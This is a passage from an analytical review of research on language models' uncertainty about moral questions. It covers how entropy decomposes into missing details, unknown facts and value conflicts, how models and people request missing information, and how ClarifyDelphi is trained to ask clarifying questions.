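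### Clarifying the question and asking again

A more promising approach is to leave the model alone and vary the question. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, do this in three steps:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one would be that "this country" means the US. In a moral case, each clarification gives a completion.
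2. The model under study answers each clarified question several times.
3. The researcher pools all the answers, computes their total entropy, and compares it with the average entropy under each clarification.

Let *Y* be the verdict and *C* the completion, and let *H* now stand for entropy, not for the badness of a crash. Then

H(Y) = H(Y | C) + I(Y; C).

The first term on the right is the average entropy that remains once the completion is known. The second, called mutual information, is the average amount by which knowing the completion reduces the entropy. It is large when the model's answers are consistent within each completion but differ between completions.

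Suppose the daughter's message has two equally likely completions. In one, her father gets lost on the way home, and the model answers "take the keys" 95% of the time. In the other, he copes well, and it gives that answer 10% of the time. Pooling the two gives 52.5%, which has an entropy of 0.998 bits. The entropies under the two completions are 0.286 and 0.469 bits, which average 0.378. The difference between the pooled entropy and this average, 0.62 bits, is due to the missing detail. The table compares this with a case where the model splits evenly under both completions.

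| "Take the keys" if he gets lost | "Take the keys" if he copes | Total entropy | Remains | Due to missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0.998 | 0.378 | 0.620 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The totals are nearly equal, but a clarifying question would help greatly in the first case and not at all in the second. *ClarifyDelphi* uses a related idea to reward questions whose possible answers would change the verdict.

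Hou and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5-turbo with 200 factual questions, some of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. They scored it by AUROC, the chance, as a percentage, that a random ambiguous question scores higher than a random clear one, so guessing would score 50. The entropy of repeated answers scored only 54.9, while the part of the uncertainty that clarifications explained scored 71.7 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and 89.8 when the annotators did. So the calculation works well when the clarifications are good, and a large part of the remaining error with GPT-4's clarifications comes from missing the right ones.

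The result also depends on the number of answers per completion. With one answer per completion, the entropy within each completion is 0, so the formula attributes every difference to the missing detail. Even with ten answers for each of two completions, chance alone will usually make the missing detail look slightly important.

The formula also works for anything else a researcher varies, so interpreting its results requires knowing what was varied. This flexibility has led to some confusing labels. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, vary the wording of a question while keeping its meaning. They call the part that the wording explains "epistemic", whereas Hou and colleagues call the part that clarifications explain "aleatoric". *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) instead disturbs the model at random while it answers trolley problems, dilemmas about whom a vehicle should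 hit. This raised total entropy, mainly through mutual information, and brought the model's choices closer to people's. Mutual information here measures how much the answers differ between the disturbed versions of the model, so it does not show whether a dilemma lacks a detail or involves conflicting values.

### Adding unknown facts and values

The same arithmetic can be extended to all three sources. The formula below is only an illustration, not an established method. Let *F* be the state of the unknown fact and *V* a value profile, meaning a particular way of weighing the considerations. The chain rule of information theory then gives

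H(Y) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; F | C) + I(Y; V | C, F) + H(Y | C, F, V).

The first term is the variation that missing details explain. The second is the variation that unknown facts explain once the details are fixed, and the third is the variation that differences in values explain once the details and facts are fixed. The last term is the variation that remains when all three are fixed.

Suppose three independent coin tosses decide whether the father gets lost, whether his yearly crash risk is 0.5% or 3%, and whether the judge is the daughter or her uncle. The daughter thinks a crash is 1,000 times as bad as the loss of independence, and the uncle thinks it is 50 times as bad. If the father gets lost, both judges would take the keys whatever the crash risk. Otherwise, they compare the expected harm of a crash with the loss of independence, as before. The father keeps his keys in only one of the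 eight combinations, where he doesn't get lost, the risk is 0.5% and the uncle is the judge.

The total entropy is 0.544 bits. The missing detail explains 0.138, the unknown fact 0.156 and the values 0.25, and nothing is left over.

These shares depend on the order of the terms. Values explain 0.138 bits if they come first, and whichever source comes last explains 0.25 bits. The three sources play the same part in this example, so the difference is due to the order alone. Averaging over all six orders would give each source a third of the total. For a chatbot, however, it makes sense to put details first, then facts, then values, because it should normally deal with them in that order. The third term then measures how much would still depend on values after the daughter had answered every question and an assessor had reported the risk.

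The shares are also averages over possible replies, and a particular reply can make the verdict less certain. If the daughter answers that her father doesn't get lost, the verdict's entropy rises from 0.544 to 0.811 bits. It was still right to ask, because the model had been more confident than the case justified.

Entropy also misses any conflict that doesn't change the verdict. At a risk of 3%, the daughter and her uncle both take the keys, so the entropy is 0, but the father still loses something that matters. The third term therefore measures only whether a conflict of values leaves the verdict open.

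### The noise that is left over

With the details, facts and values fixed, any remaining variation should be noise or inconsistency, and it can be large. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models simulated jobs with a moral choice, such as whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer on a small budget. They wrote each scenario in five wordings that kept every morally relevant feature the same, varied the stakes over five levels, and ran each combination 100 times. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often the model chose a given action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one case. The largest change for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 99 points.

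This is a serious problem for input clarification, because a researcher who writes each completion in only one wording could easily mistake an effect of that size for the effect of a missing detail. It would be safer to write every completion in several wordings and treat wording as a separate variable. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) had already done something similar with question forms, computing the entropy of a model's choices both for a fixed form and for a randomly selected one. The amount by which the entropy for a random form exceeds the average entropy for a fixed form is due to the form of the question.

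Libert and colleagues' experiment also includes something close to a difference in values. In one scenario, a customer asks a financial company's agent about its data policies, and the agent's instructions favour sending a link over giving the details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the details almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed the instructions 85–90% of the time. Pooling equal numbers of their choices gives an entropy of about 1 bit, of which roughly 0.7 bits depend on which model answered. Most of the other models each split almost evenly between the two options, so most of their entropy would remain once the model is known.

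Libert and colleagues treat an even split as a fault, because nobody can predict what such a model will do. That is reasonable for an agent with a job to do, but it doesn't show that the split is noise. A judge who finds two options on a par, in Chang's sense, has no reason to choose the same one every time. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) concludes that indecision in some models reflects chance more than genuine ambiguity, whereas *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) treats indecision as worth comparing between people and models in its own right. Allowing the answer "neither is better" would help to distinguish noise from parity, because a model that gives that answer consistently across different wordings is behaving differently from one that alternates between "take" and "leave".

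### Diagnosing the source from the answers

Generating completions takes effort, so some researchers try to infer the source of ambiguity from the answers themselves. Nan and colleagues, whose test on the Canadian prime minister question came up earlier, asked OpenAI's o1-mini to decide whether the answers reflected an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both. Their prompt attributed the answers to a fictional person called Tom, because earlier work suggested that models reason more reliably about other people's answers than about their own.

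After clarification, the entropy of Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers on one set of factual questions fell by 37.1% where the diagnosis was ambiguity, 28.1% where it was both ambiguity and a knowledge gap, and 24.3% where it was a knowledge gap alone. This is the expected order, and it also held for GPT-3.5-turbo and on a second dataset. But the differences are modest. If the diagnoses were accurate, clarification should hardly have helped with the knowledge gaps. Nan and colleagues suggest that it also improves the model's understanding in those cases. Some of the diagnoses may also have been wrong, and there were no correct labels to check them against.

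They also tested whether the diagnosing model could identify which piece of knowledge was missing. They searched the web for a passage on the missing concept and placed it before the question. On physics questions where GPT-4o had been uncertain, its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 72.2%. Smaller models gained much less, partly because they still made calculation errors.

This approach is harder to apply to moral questions. If five answers mention the father's independence and five mention pedestrians, the model may have conflicting values, or it may have assumed different details about the father and given the reason that fits each case. The answers could look the same either way. Clarifying the question and asking again would be a useful check, but moral questions often have no correct answer that could confirm the diagnosis. The diagnosing model also has only three labels to choose from, and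 none covers conflicting values, so it would have to label such a conflict as an ambiguous question or a lack of knowledge.

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, separate three sources of uncertainty by varying one thing at a time. They measure "input ambiguity" by asking the model five paraphrases of a question, "knowledge gaps" by asking five slightly retrained copies of the model the same question, and "decoding randomness" by sampling five answers from one copy. The table shows how well each score predicts wrong answers, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

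| Questions | Model | Input ambiguity | Knowledge gaps | Decoding randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Llama 3 (8B) | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| Trivia | Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| School mathematics | Llama 3 (8B) | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| School mathematics | Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

The knowledge score predicted errors on trivia no better than chance, although missing knowledge should be the main cause of errors there. This makes it doubtful that five lightly retrained copies of a model can detect missing knowledge. The other two scores did predict these errors, but that doesn't show that they identify the source. Taparia and colleagues acknowledge that the three scores overlap and don't add up to a total.

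A more basic flaw in the measure of input ambiguity is that paraphrases of a moral question can all omit the same detail. Five paraphrases of "My father has dementia and still drives" all leave out whether he gets lost. If the model answers each one as though he copes well, the score is 0 and the measure fails to detect the missing detail. A high score shows that the model is sensitive to wording, which may be true even when the question is complete.

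Lin and colleagues sorted 120 papers by the source of uncertainty, the method of estimating it and the stage of an agent's work at which it arises. Two annotators classified each paper independently. When they disagreed, a language model proposed a resolution and a third annotator made the decision. The resulting taxonomy is useful for choosing a method, but it doesn't attribute the uncertainty in any particular question to a source. Their experiments also give reason to doubt the shortcut of asking a model how sure it is. On tasks of up to 50 steps, the confidence that four models stated did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

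Ahdritz and colleagues found that small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity could distinguish inherently unanswerable questions from questions that a larger model could answer. Internal activity might therefore contain information about the source of ambiguity that repeated answers don't reveal, though the result concerned only what can be known, not what matters morally.

### Separating human disagreement from a model's ignorance

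In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) made an early attempt to separate sources of uncertainty on moral questions. They collected 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other members had posted 626,714 judgements, each blaming the author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or answering "need more info". Models had to predict how these votes would divide.

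Most models of the time gave each verdict a single probability. Lourie and colleagues pointed out that 50% could mean either that the model predicts an evenly split community, or that it predicts a unanimous one but gives each verdict equal odds. To separate these cases, they had the model predict a range of possible vote shares, using a Dirichlet-multinomial distribution. A narrow peak at 50% then indicates a confident prediction of controversy, while a wide spread indicates uncertainty about how the community will vote.

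The number of votes matters for the same reason. In one anecdote, the author shut the door in a salesperson's face, and all seven voters blamed the salesperson. If a quarter of the community disagreed, seven voters would still agree on that verdict about 13% of the time. The median anecdote had only eight votes, so a model that learned only the majority verdict would miss a lot of disagreement.

The change improved predictions slightly. The best model's cross-entropy, an error score where lower is better, fell from 1.046 to 1.030 on the test anecdotes, against an estimated best possible score of 0.742. But in a controlled comparison on other anecdotes, the new method and training the same model on plain vote shares both scored 1.027. The gain may therefore come from using every vote instead of the majority verdict, so it isn't good evidence that the model had learned to tell controversy from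 its own uncertainty.

Even a perfect separation would show only that people disagree, and any of the three sources can cause disagreement. Only 2.1% of the judgements were requests for more information, so the votes give little help in identifying which source caused a disagreement.

### Who writes the completions, and whose values count?

Annotators can list the readings of a factual question and look up the answer to each, but for a moral question someone has to decide which details to consider and how likely each one is. These choices can greatly change the result. If 90% of the daughters who send this message have fathers who get lost, the missing detail in the first worked example explains 0.27 bits instead of 0.62. If the person writing the completions doesn't think of getting lost, the detail explains nothing, and it seems that no question could clarify the case.

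Completions can also add things other than missing details. "His yearly crash risk is 2%" is an unknown fact, not a detail the daughter left out. "He is selfishly putting children in danger" contains a judgement as well as a description, so it partly decides the case it is supposed to clarify. A reasonable rule is to include only details that the asker could supply and that people with different values could describe in the same words.

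Hou and colleagues suggest showing the generated clarifications to the user, who picks the one that applies. This would work well for the daughter because she knows which description fits her father, so nobody has to estimate how common each kind of father is. The clarifications would still have to include one that mentions getting lost.

Value profiles are harder, because she can't look up which one is correct. In the example with three coin tosses, replacing the uncle with a second person who shares the daughter's weighting would reduce the total entropy to 0. Every verdict would be "take the keys", and the case would look settled because the panel included nobody who disagreed. Adding more people like the uncle would make it look more contested. Lourie and colleagues similarly warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another.

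The right panel depends on the purpose. A licensing agency that wants to know how controversial a rule would be could sample the public. The daughter needs to know whether her decision depends on how she weighs her father's independence, so the profiles should cover the weightings she finds reasonable. A chatbot could also ask her about these weightings, but she may not have settled on any beforehand.

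## Do people and models notice when details are missing?

People will often judge a story that leaves out a great deal. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) collected judgements of 300 short scenarios. One reads, "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night." It doesn't mention whether the stranger was armed, whether the farmer shouted a warning or whether anyone died. Even so, about 59% of respondents supported the farmer, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him, which corresponds to ten, four and three people out of 17. Those were the only options, so some of the neutral respondents may have wanted to know more, but most respondents took a side.

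Models also fill in missing details. Morlat and colleagues had language models record which features each scenario contained, and the record for this one includes "Armed attacker", though the sentence mentions no weapon except the farmer's. A model seems to have added the attacker's weapon, the detail that would do most to justify the shooting.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, describe editing habits that help to explain this. People who write moral vignettes (short test stories) keep the details that obviously matter, cut irrelevant ones, choose loaded verbs such as "steal", and end with a forced choice. Readers then assume, as they would in conversation, that everything mentioned is relevant, and they probably also assume that nothing important has been left out. The second assumption is reasonable in a test but risky with a message like the daughter's,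 because she may not know which details about her father matter.

### How much do added details change verdicts?

Guessing would do little harm if the guessed details seldom changed the verdict. Morlat and colleagues' scenarios give some idea of how often such details change it. The scenarios cover 50 versions of each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying for one's own interest, stealing and joining an illegal protest. The 101 participants were in six groups, each of which judged 50 scenarios.

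A program called COMETH then sorts the versions of each act by how people's judgements divided. It compares the shares of blame, neutrality and support for a new scenario with the average shares in each existing cluster, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The scenario joins the closest cluster if the divergence is below 0.12, and otherwise starts a new one. COMETH also merges clusters that have become nearly alike. The farmer's scenario joined a cluster with average shares of 59% support, 33% neutral and 8% blame, from which it diverges by about 0.06.

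COMETH found four clusters for euthanasia, five each for killing to protect and lying for one's own interest, and six for each of the other acts. In the euthanasia scenarios, explicit consent strongly suggested that a version belonged to a cluster people mostly supported. Someone who writes only "a doctor performed euthanasia" therefore leaves out whether there was explicit consent, which could easily reverse the verdict.

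The number of clusters is probably too high. Morlat and colleagues chose the 0.12 threshold using artificial scenarios with 1,000 judgements each, but each real scenario had only about 17. With so few judgements, roughly one scenario in eight would exceed the threshold by chance, even if opinion about it exactly matched an existing cluster. A simpler clustering method found two to four clusters per act, and even two are enough to show that naming the act doesn't determine the verdict.

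Morlat and colleagues also asked three models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next 80B) to judge the scenarios directly. They report that the models matched the majority of people about 30% of the time, roughly what random guessing among three labels would achieve. COMETH, which used the same models only to describe the scenarios, reached about 60%. Their detailed results give higher averages for direct prompting, from 31% to 64% depending on the model and prompt, but seem to count invalid answers as matches. Under one prompt, Llama gave no valid label for any euthanasia scenario and still scored 100%. Subtracting the invalid answers brings the overall average back to about 30%. The invalid answers would be interesting to read, because a refusal, a hedge and a request for more information would all have counted as the same error.

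*Contextual MoralChoice*, the dataset used in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, allows a more controlled comparison. It contains 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. Each dilemma has up to three variations. One states the benefit of breaking the rule ("to prevent greater loss of life"), another describes the suffering vividly ("terrified screams"), and the third replaces strangers with people close to the decision-maker ("your family"). Each of 22 models received every version 60 times, with ten repetitions for each combination of three question forms and two option orders.

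Most variations made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the action that breaks the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the shifts were 12.2 points for a close relationship, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for an explicit benefit. On average, models showed the reverse order, shifting most for an explicit benefit. Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models shifted less than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more.

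The shifts were about as large in models that seldom broke the rules as in models that often did. So a model that gives a firm verdict on a short description may give a different one on a longer description.

Only some of these variations supply a missing fact. The one that says the hostages are your family comes closest, since "hostages" leaves open who they are. The variations that mention the hostages' terror or the benefit of rescuing them mostly change the emphasis, because a reader could guess the first and the second was already fairly clear. The experiment shows that context affects verdicts, but it doesn't show whether the models or the people noticed when context was missing, because neither could ask a question before choosing.

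### Requests for information on "Am I the Asshole"

On "Am I the Asshole", the Reddit forum that supplied the anecdotes for *Scruples*, people can give the verdict INFO when they need more information. This verdict is separate from "no one at fault" and "everyone at fault", so members can distinguish a story they find incomplete from one where they find the blame evenly spread.

INFO verdicts are uncommon. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of over 7 million verdicts from 2013 to April 2020, of which 4.49% were INFO. This is about twice the share that Lourie and colleagues found in their smaller collection, but more than 95% of verdicts still came from people who felt able to judge.

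The figure understates how often people asked. The 7 million verdicts came from 15 million comments, and many of the comments without a verdict label may have been questions. Also, once one member has asked whether the poster apologised, nobody else needs to. If INFO verdicts were spread evenly across posts, a thread with 50 verdicts would contain at least one INFO verdict about 90% of the time. They probably cluster on the vaguest posts, which would lower that percentage. Even so, a crowd can catch a gap that most of its members miss, while a person who consults a chatbot usually gets an answer from only one model.

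Chen and colleagues left INFO verdicts out of their experiment because those commenters hadn't chosen a side. Their 2,159 participants had to say whether the poster was at fault and how confident they were, so a participant who wanted another fact could only report low confidence. Low confidence doesn't reliably show that someone wanted more facts, because it can have many other causes. For example, when participants saw how divided the forum was, without any new facts or arguments, 15.9% of their judgements changed or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in the control group.

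*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compared seven models with the forum by giving them 10,826 posts and the forum's definitions of all five verdicts. In one post, the writer refuses to go into a shop to buy an emergency contraceptive pill for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety. The writer presumably knows whether her sister got the pill in the end, but she doesn't say. The top comment blames the writer for choosing a moment when her sister's life "is about to be completely ruined". Llama 2 7B also blames her, because she "made her go into the store alone", but the post never says that the sister went in. The top commenter and the seven models gave four different verdicts, none of which was INFO.

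The table shows how often each model used INFO across all the posts. The last column adds together "no one at fault" and "everyone at fault".

| Judge | INFO | No one or everyone at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Forum (top comment) | about 2% | about 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | probably about 11% |
| Claude Haiku | at most 4.8% | at most 4.8% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | at most 4.6% | at most 4.6% |
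| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 20.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.3% | 74.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 0% | 24.4% |

Sachdeva and van Nuenen report only the one-sided verdicts for Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 Bison, so the upper limits are the share left over, which is split between the two columns. The shares they report for GPT-4 add up to only 88%, most likely because they printed two of them as fractions instead of percentages. GPT-4's INFO rate may therefore be slightly above 0%.

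Mistral 7B used INFO far more often than any other model, but this is weak evidence that it noticed missing details. INFO may have been another way to avoid choosing, since the model declined to blame a single side in 86% of the posts. It also agreed with the forum less often than chance would predict.

The other rates are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If INFO is the forum's verdict on 2% of posts, a model that never uses it will still agree with the forum 98% of the time about whether to ask for more information. A more useful measure would be whether the models asked about the same posts as people did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen left INFO out when they compared the votes of models and people, because both used it so rarely.

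In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four later models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The models gave no verdict 0.2% of the time when the prompt asked for an explanation and then one of the five verdicts. The rate was 2.0% when similar instructions came in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, and 21.0% when the models received only the post and could reply freely.

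The 21.0% is at best a rough upper limit on how often the models, when not forced to choose, withheld a verdict because details were missing. Another language model sorted the free replies into the forum's five categories, and it put advice without a verdict in the same category as INFO, so "Talk to your sister and tell her how you felt" would count the same as "Did she get the pill?" Human annotators who sorted 100 of the replies agreed on only 66.1% of them, and they often disagreed about whether a reply was INFO or "no one at fault".

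The two lower rates have a different problem, which is that the sample excluded any post GPT-4.1 had initially marked INFO. Those posts would have been the most likely to prompt a request for details. They were excluded because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose posts so that GPT-4.1's initial verdicts were divided equally among the four kinds of blame.

### What happens when models are told to look for gaps?

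Kilov and colleagues directly tested how well models and people name missing information, as one of five parts of moral competence. They asked both to identify the morally relevant features of a story, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach an overall judgement and say what further information might be relevant.

The first experiment used 12 vignettes from four published collections. Six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3) answered all five questions about each vignette. Twenty-two people without philosophical training responded to three vignettes each, and Kilov and colleagues kept the best of the four to six human responses to each vignette. A separate group of 590 raters, who weren't told which responses came from models, then chose the better response in each pair on each of the five tasks.

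The second experiment used new vignettes based on unpublished stories, which the models couldn't have seen in training. GPT-4o rewrote the stories to remove loaded language and hide the relevant features among irrelevant details, and a moral philosopher picked the best 12. This time the experiment had 586 raters, and professional philosophers also wrote responses.

The table lists the models that differed significantly from lay people. The philosophers didn't differ significantly from them on any task.

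| Task | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Identify relevant features | Better: GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 |
| Weigh the features | Better: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Give reasons | Better: GPT-4o | None |
| Reach an overall judgement | Better: Llama 3.3 | None |
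| Name further information | Better: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Better: Gemini 1.5 Flash |

So four of the six models beat lay people at naming further information on the published vignettes, but only one did on the new ones. The size of the advantage matters too. Kilov and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength *β* such that the chance of *i* beating *j* is

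1 / (1 + e^−(*β*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ)).

With lay people set at 0, the four successful models had strengths of 0.16 to 0.22 on the published vignettes, so raters would prefer their answers to the lay answers only 54–55% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a strength of −0.35 at identifying relevant features in the new vignettes, so raters would prefer its answers about 41% of the time. These differences are modest, although selecting the best human responses made the comparison harder for the models.

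Kilov and colleagues suggest that earlier tests overstated models' ability because the relevant details were already picked out in the vignettes, which may also have appeared in the training data. Either problem could also explain why three models lost their lead at naming further information. The longer, messier stories may also have left fewer obvious gaps to name. Both the lay respondents and the raters changed between the experiments. The raters were mostly North American in the first and mostly British in the second.

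Oddly, Gemini 1.5 Flash was worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features of the new vignettes but better at naming what else to find out. A model that can't identify the relevant details might still impress raters with a long list of questions. The raters only compared the two answers, and nobody tested whether the requested information would have changed the verdict.

A more important limitation is that the fifth question prompted the models to look for missing information. It tested whether they could name the gaps, as if the daughter had asked a chatbot, "What else would you want to know about my father?" But she asked whether to take his keys, and Kilov and colleagues' experiments don't show whether any of these models would have asked her anything before answering.

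A model might well be able to name a gap and still not raise it. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found a difference of this kind for moral considerations in general. They used MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which people had written checklists of what a good analysis should cover. They compared how much of these checklists models covered in an ordinary open-ended answer with how much they covered when asked to write a checklist of their own. On 100 cases, the scores were:

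| Model | Open-ended answer | Own checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that earlier evaluations underestimated models because an open question doesn't elicit everything they know. This is plausible, and open questions may also underestimate how well models notice missing details. But the small Llama model scored nearly as well as GPT-5.4 when it wrote a checklist, which suggests that a long list can cover most of the expected points without much judgement about which are important.

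Zhu and Lazar also point out that a good answer need not mention every consideration. Similarly, a chatbot need not ask about every missing detail. If it asked the daughter for 20 details, it would miss very little, but she would probably give up before the end.

### How could a test show that a model has noticed?

Baan and colleagues' models seldom asked about ambiguous factual questions, which is some reason to doubt that models would ask about moral ones. A direct test for moral questions would give a model two versions of the same case without telling it to look for gaps. One version of the daughter's message could leave out that her father gets lost, and the other could leave out only that his car is blue. If the model asks for more information in 40% of the first kind of case and 5% of the second, it is responding to the missing detail. If it asks in 40% of both, it is asking regardless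 of which detail is missing. We can't tell which explains Mistral 7B's 11.3%, because Sachdeva and van Nuenen had no matched versions to compare.

Researchers would also need to check what the model asks, since it might respond to the message about the father by asking how old he is. Conditional answers should also count, because they identify the missing detail as clearly as a question does.

Morlat and colleagues' scenarios could supply some of the material. Explicit consent helps distinguish the euthanasia cases that people support, so a researcher could remove it from one copy of a scenario and remove the hospital's name from another. People should judge both copies too, with INFO among their options. Otherwise, a model's failure to ask could seem peculiar to models even if most people would have made the same assumption.

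## How are models trained to ask before they judge?

A model that can name a missing detail when prompted may still give a verdict without asking for it. Standard tests seldom penalise this. Kilov and colleagues warn that a model that always gives a verdict can score well on such tests and still fail people whose descriptions leave something out. Several groups have therefore trained models to ask for missing details.

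Work on training models to ask before making moral judgements began in 2022 with ClarifyDelphi, in which Pyatkin and colleagues extended an earlier model, Delphi, with one that asks clarifying questions. Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Given a short description such as "lying to a friend", it assigns probabilities to three verdicts, "bad", "ok" and "good", but it cannot ask why the person lied.

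### How ClarifyDelphi learns what to ask

Pyatkin and colleagues started by collecting questions from people. They showed each of 6,425 short situations to five online workers in the United States and told them to imagine that a friend or colleague had come for advice. The workers had to write a question whose answer might change their judgement. For "I married my sister's friend", the example in the instructions was "What does your sister think about this?"

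Two or more of the workers wrote the same question word for word in only 10% of situations, although three of the five asked about the service in some form for "tipping people decently". Many different questions can be reasonable for one situation, so comparing a new question with the workers' questions is a poor way to grade it.

A small language model first learned to imitate the workers. Pyatkin and colleagues then improved it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the ones that earn more. The reward for a question depends on whether the default verdict is defeasible, meaning that further information can strengthen, weaken or overturn it. The calculation has five steps:

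1. The question model writes a question about a situation. For offering someone a cup of coffee, it might be "Who did you offer it to?"
2. A second model imagines one answer that strengthens the default verdict ("a colleague") and one that weakens it ("a toddler"). A filter removes answers that contradict the situation or add nothing to it.
3. A third model fuses each answer with the situation, giving a sentence such as "offering a cup of coffee to a toddler".
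4. Delphi assigns its three probabilities to each of the two sentences.
5. The reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when they are identical and grows as they differ.

Training the second model required examples of answers that have opposite effects on a moral judgment. Pyatkin and colleagues got most of them from an existing collection of moral statements, each paired with facts that strengthen or weaken it. For each fact, the language model GPT-3 wrote a question that the fact could answer. For the statement that your kids should be your number one priority, the question "What are your kids' ages?" fit both kinds of fact. The statement becomes more convincing if the kids are toddlers and less convincing if they are adults.

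The reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much each update can change the question model. A further penalty keeps the model close to the version that imitated people. Without this penalty, the model could start asking odd questions that happen to make Delphi's probabilities diverge. After training, the question model needs only the situation to produce a question, and a real user supplies the answer.

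### What the reward measures

Let *P* and *Q* be Delphi's probabilities after the strengthening and the weakening answer, and let *M* be their average. With *H* standing for entropy, the reward is

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)].

If the two answers are equally likely, *M* is the distribution of the pooled verdict, so the reward equals the part of the entropy that the missing detail explains. In the earlier car-keys example, the model outputs "take the keys" 95% of the time if the father gets lost and 10% of the time if he copes, so the reward for asking whether he gets lost is 0.62 bits.

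Real answers are rarely equally likely, but the answer model always has to generate one of each kind, however far-fetched. Suppose only one father in a hundred has the problem a question asks about, and the verdicts are the same as above. The reward for the question is still 0.62 bits, although the detail now explains only about 0.03 bits of the entropy. ClarifyDelphi's reward therefore favours questions with dramatic possible answers, including some that almost nobody would give.

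### Did people find the questions useful?

Pyatkin and colleagues tested the system on 500 new situations. Raters first removed irrelevant or uninformative questions. They then judged each situation and said whether they could think of one answer to the question that would make them more sure of their judgment and another that would change it. The table gives the share of questions for which they could think of both, followed by two measures that use Delphi as the judge.

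| System | Raters could think of both | Average divergence | Answers that flipped Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 44% | 0.191 | 25% |
| A plain "why" question | 37% | 0.159 | 22% |
| Ranking by divergence | 35% | 0.259 | 33% |
| No reinforcement learning | 34% | 0.144 | 21% |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped ClarifyDelphi, but just asking "why" achieved most of the same result. ClarifyDelphi led by seven points, or at most 35 of the 500 questions. For 53% of its questions, raters couldn't think of an answer that would change their minds.

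The ranking system writes questions with up to 14 different opening words, calculates the divergence for each, and asks the one that scores highest. It easily scores best on Delphi's measure, but people found its questions less useful than ClarifyDelphi's. Delphi's judgments sometimes change sharply in response to details that people think are irrelevant, and searching directly for high scores will find those cases. Pyatkin and colleagues similarly conclude that Delphi's probabilities are not always well calibrated and that relying on them too much can spread its errors.

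Some of the published sample questions are good, such as "What is your friend's wish?" for "respecting your friend's wishes". Others don't ask for a missing detail. For "smoking in one's own home", ClarifyDelphi generates "What are the risks?", but a smoker may well not know the risks, and an adviser should be telling him about them. The reward doesn't depend on whether the user can answer the question.

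ClarifyDelphi also asks a question about every situation, even "trying to poison your child", which the instructions to the workers give as a case where no answer is likely to change anyone's mind. It gives Delphi's default verdict along with the question, takes the answer, and can repeat this for up to three turns. After that, the sentences that combine the situation with the answers start to deteriorate.

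A threshold could keep the system from asking when even the best available question has a low divergence. This would prevent some pointless questions, but it wouldn't identify the source of the difficulty, because divergence is low both when the verdict is obvious and when values conflict and Delphi stays evenly split whatever the answer. ClarifyDelphi doesn't use the entropy left after the answer, which would separate the two cases because it is near 0 in the first and high in the second.

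Raters also had to imagine the answers. Pyatkin and colleagues didn't test whether people with a real problem ended up with better verdicts.

### How much is an answer worth?

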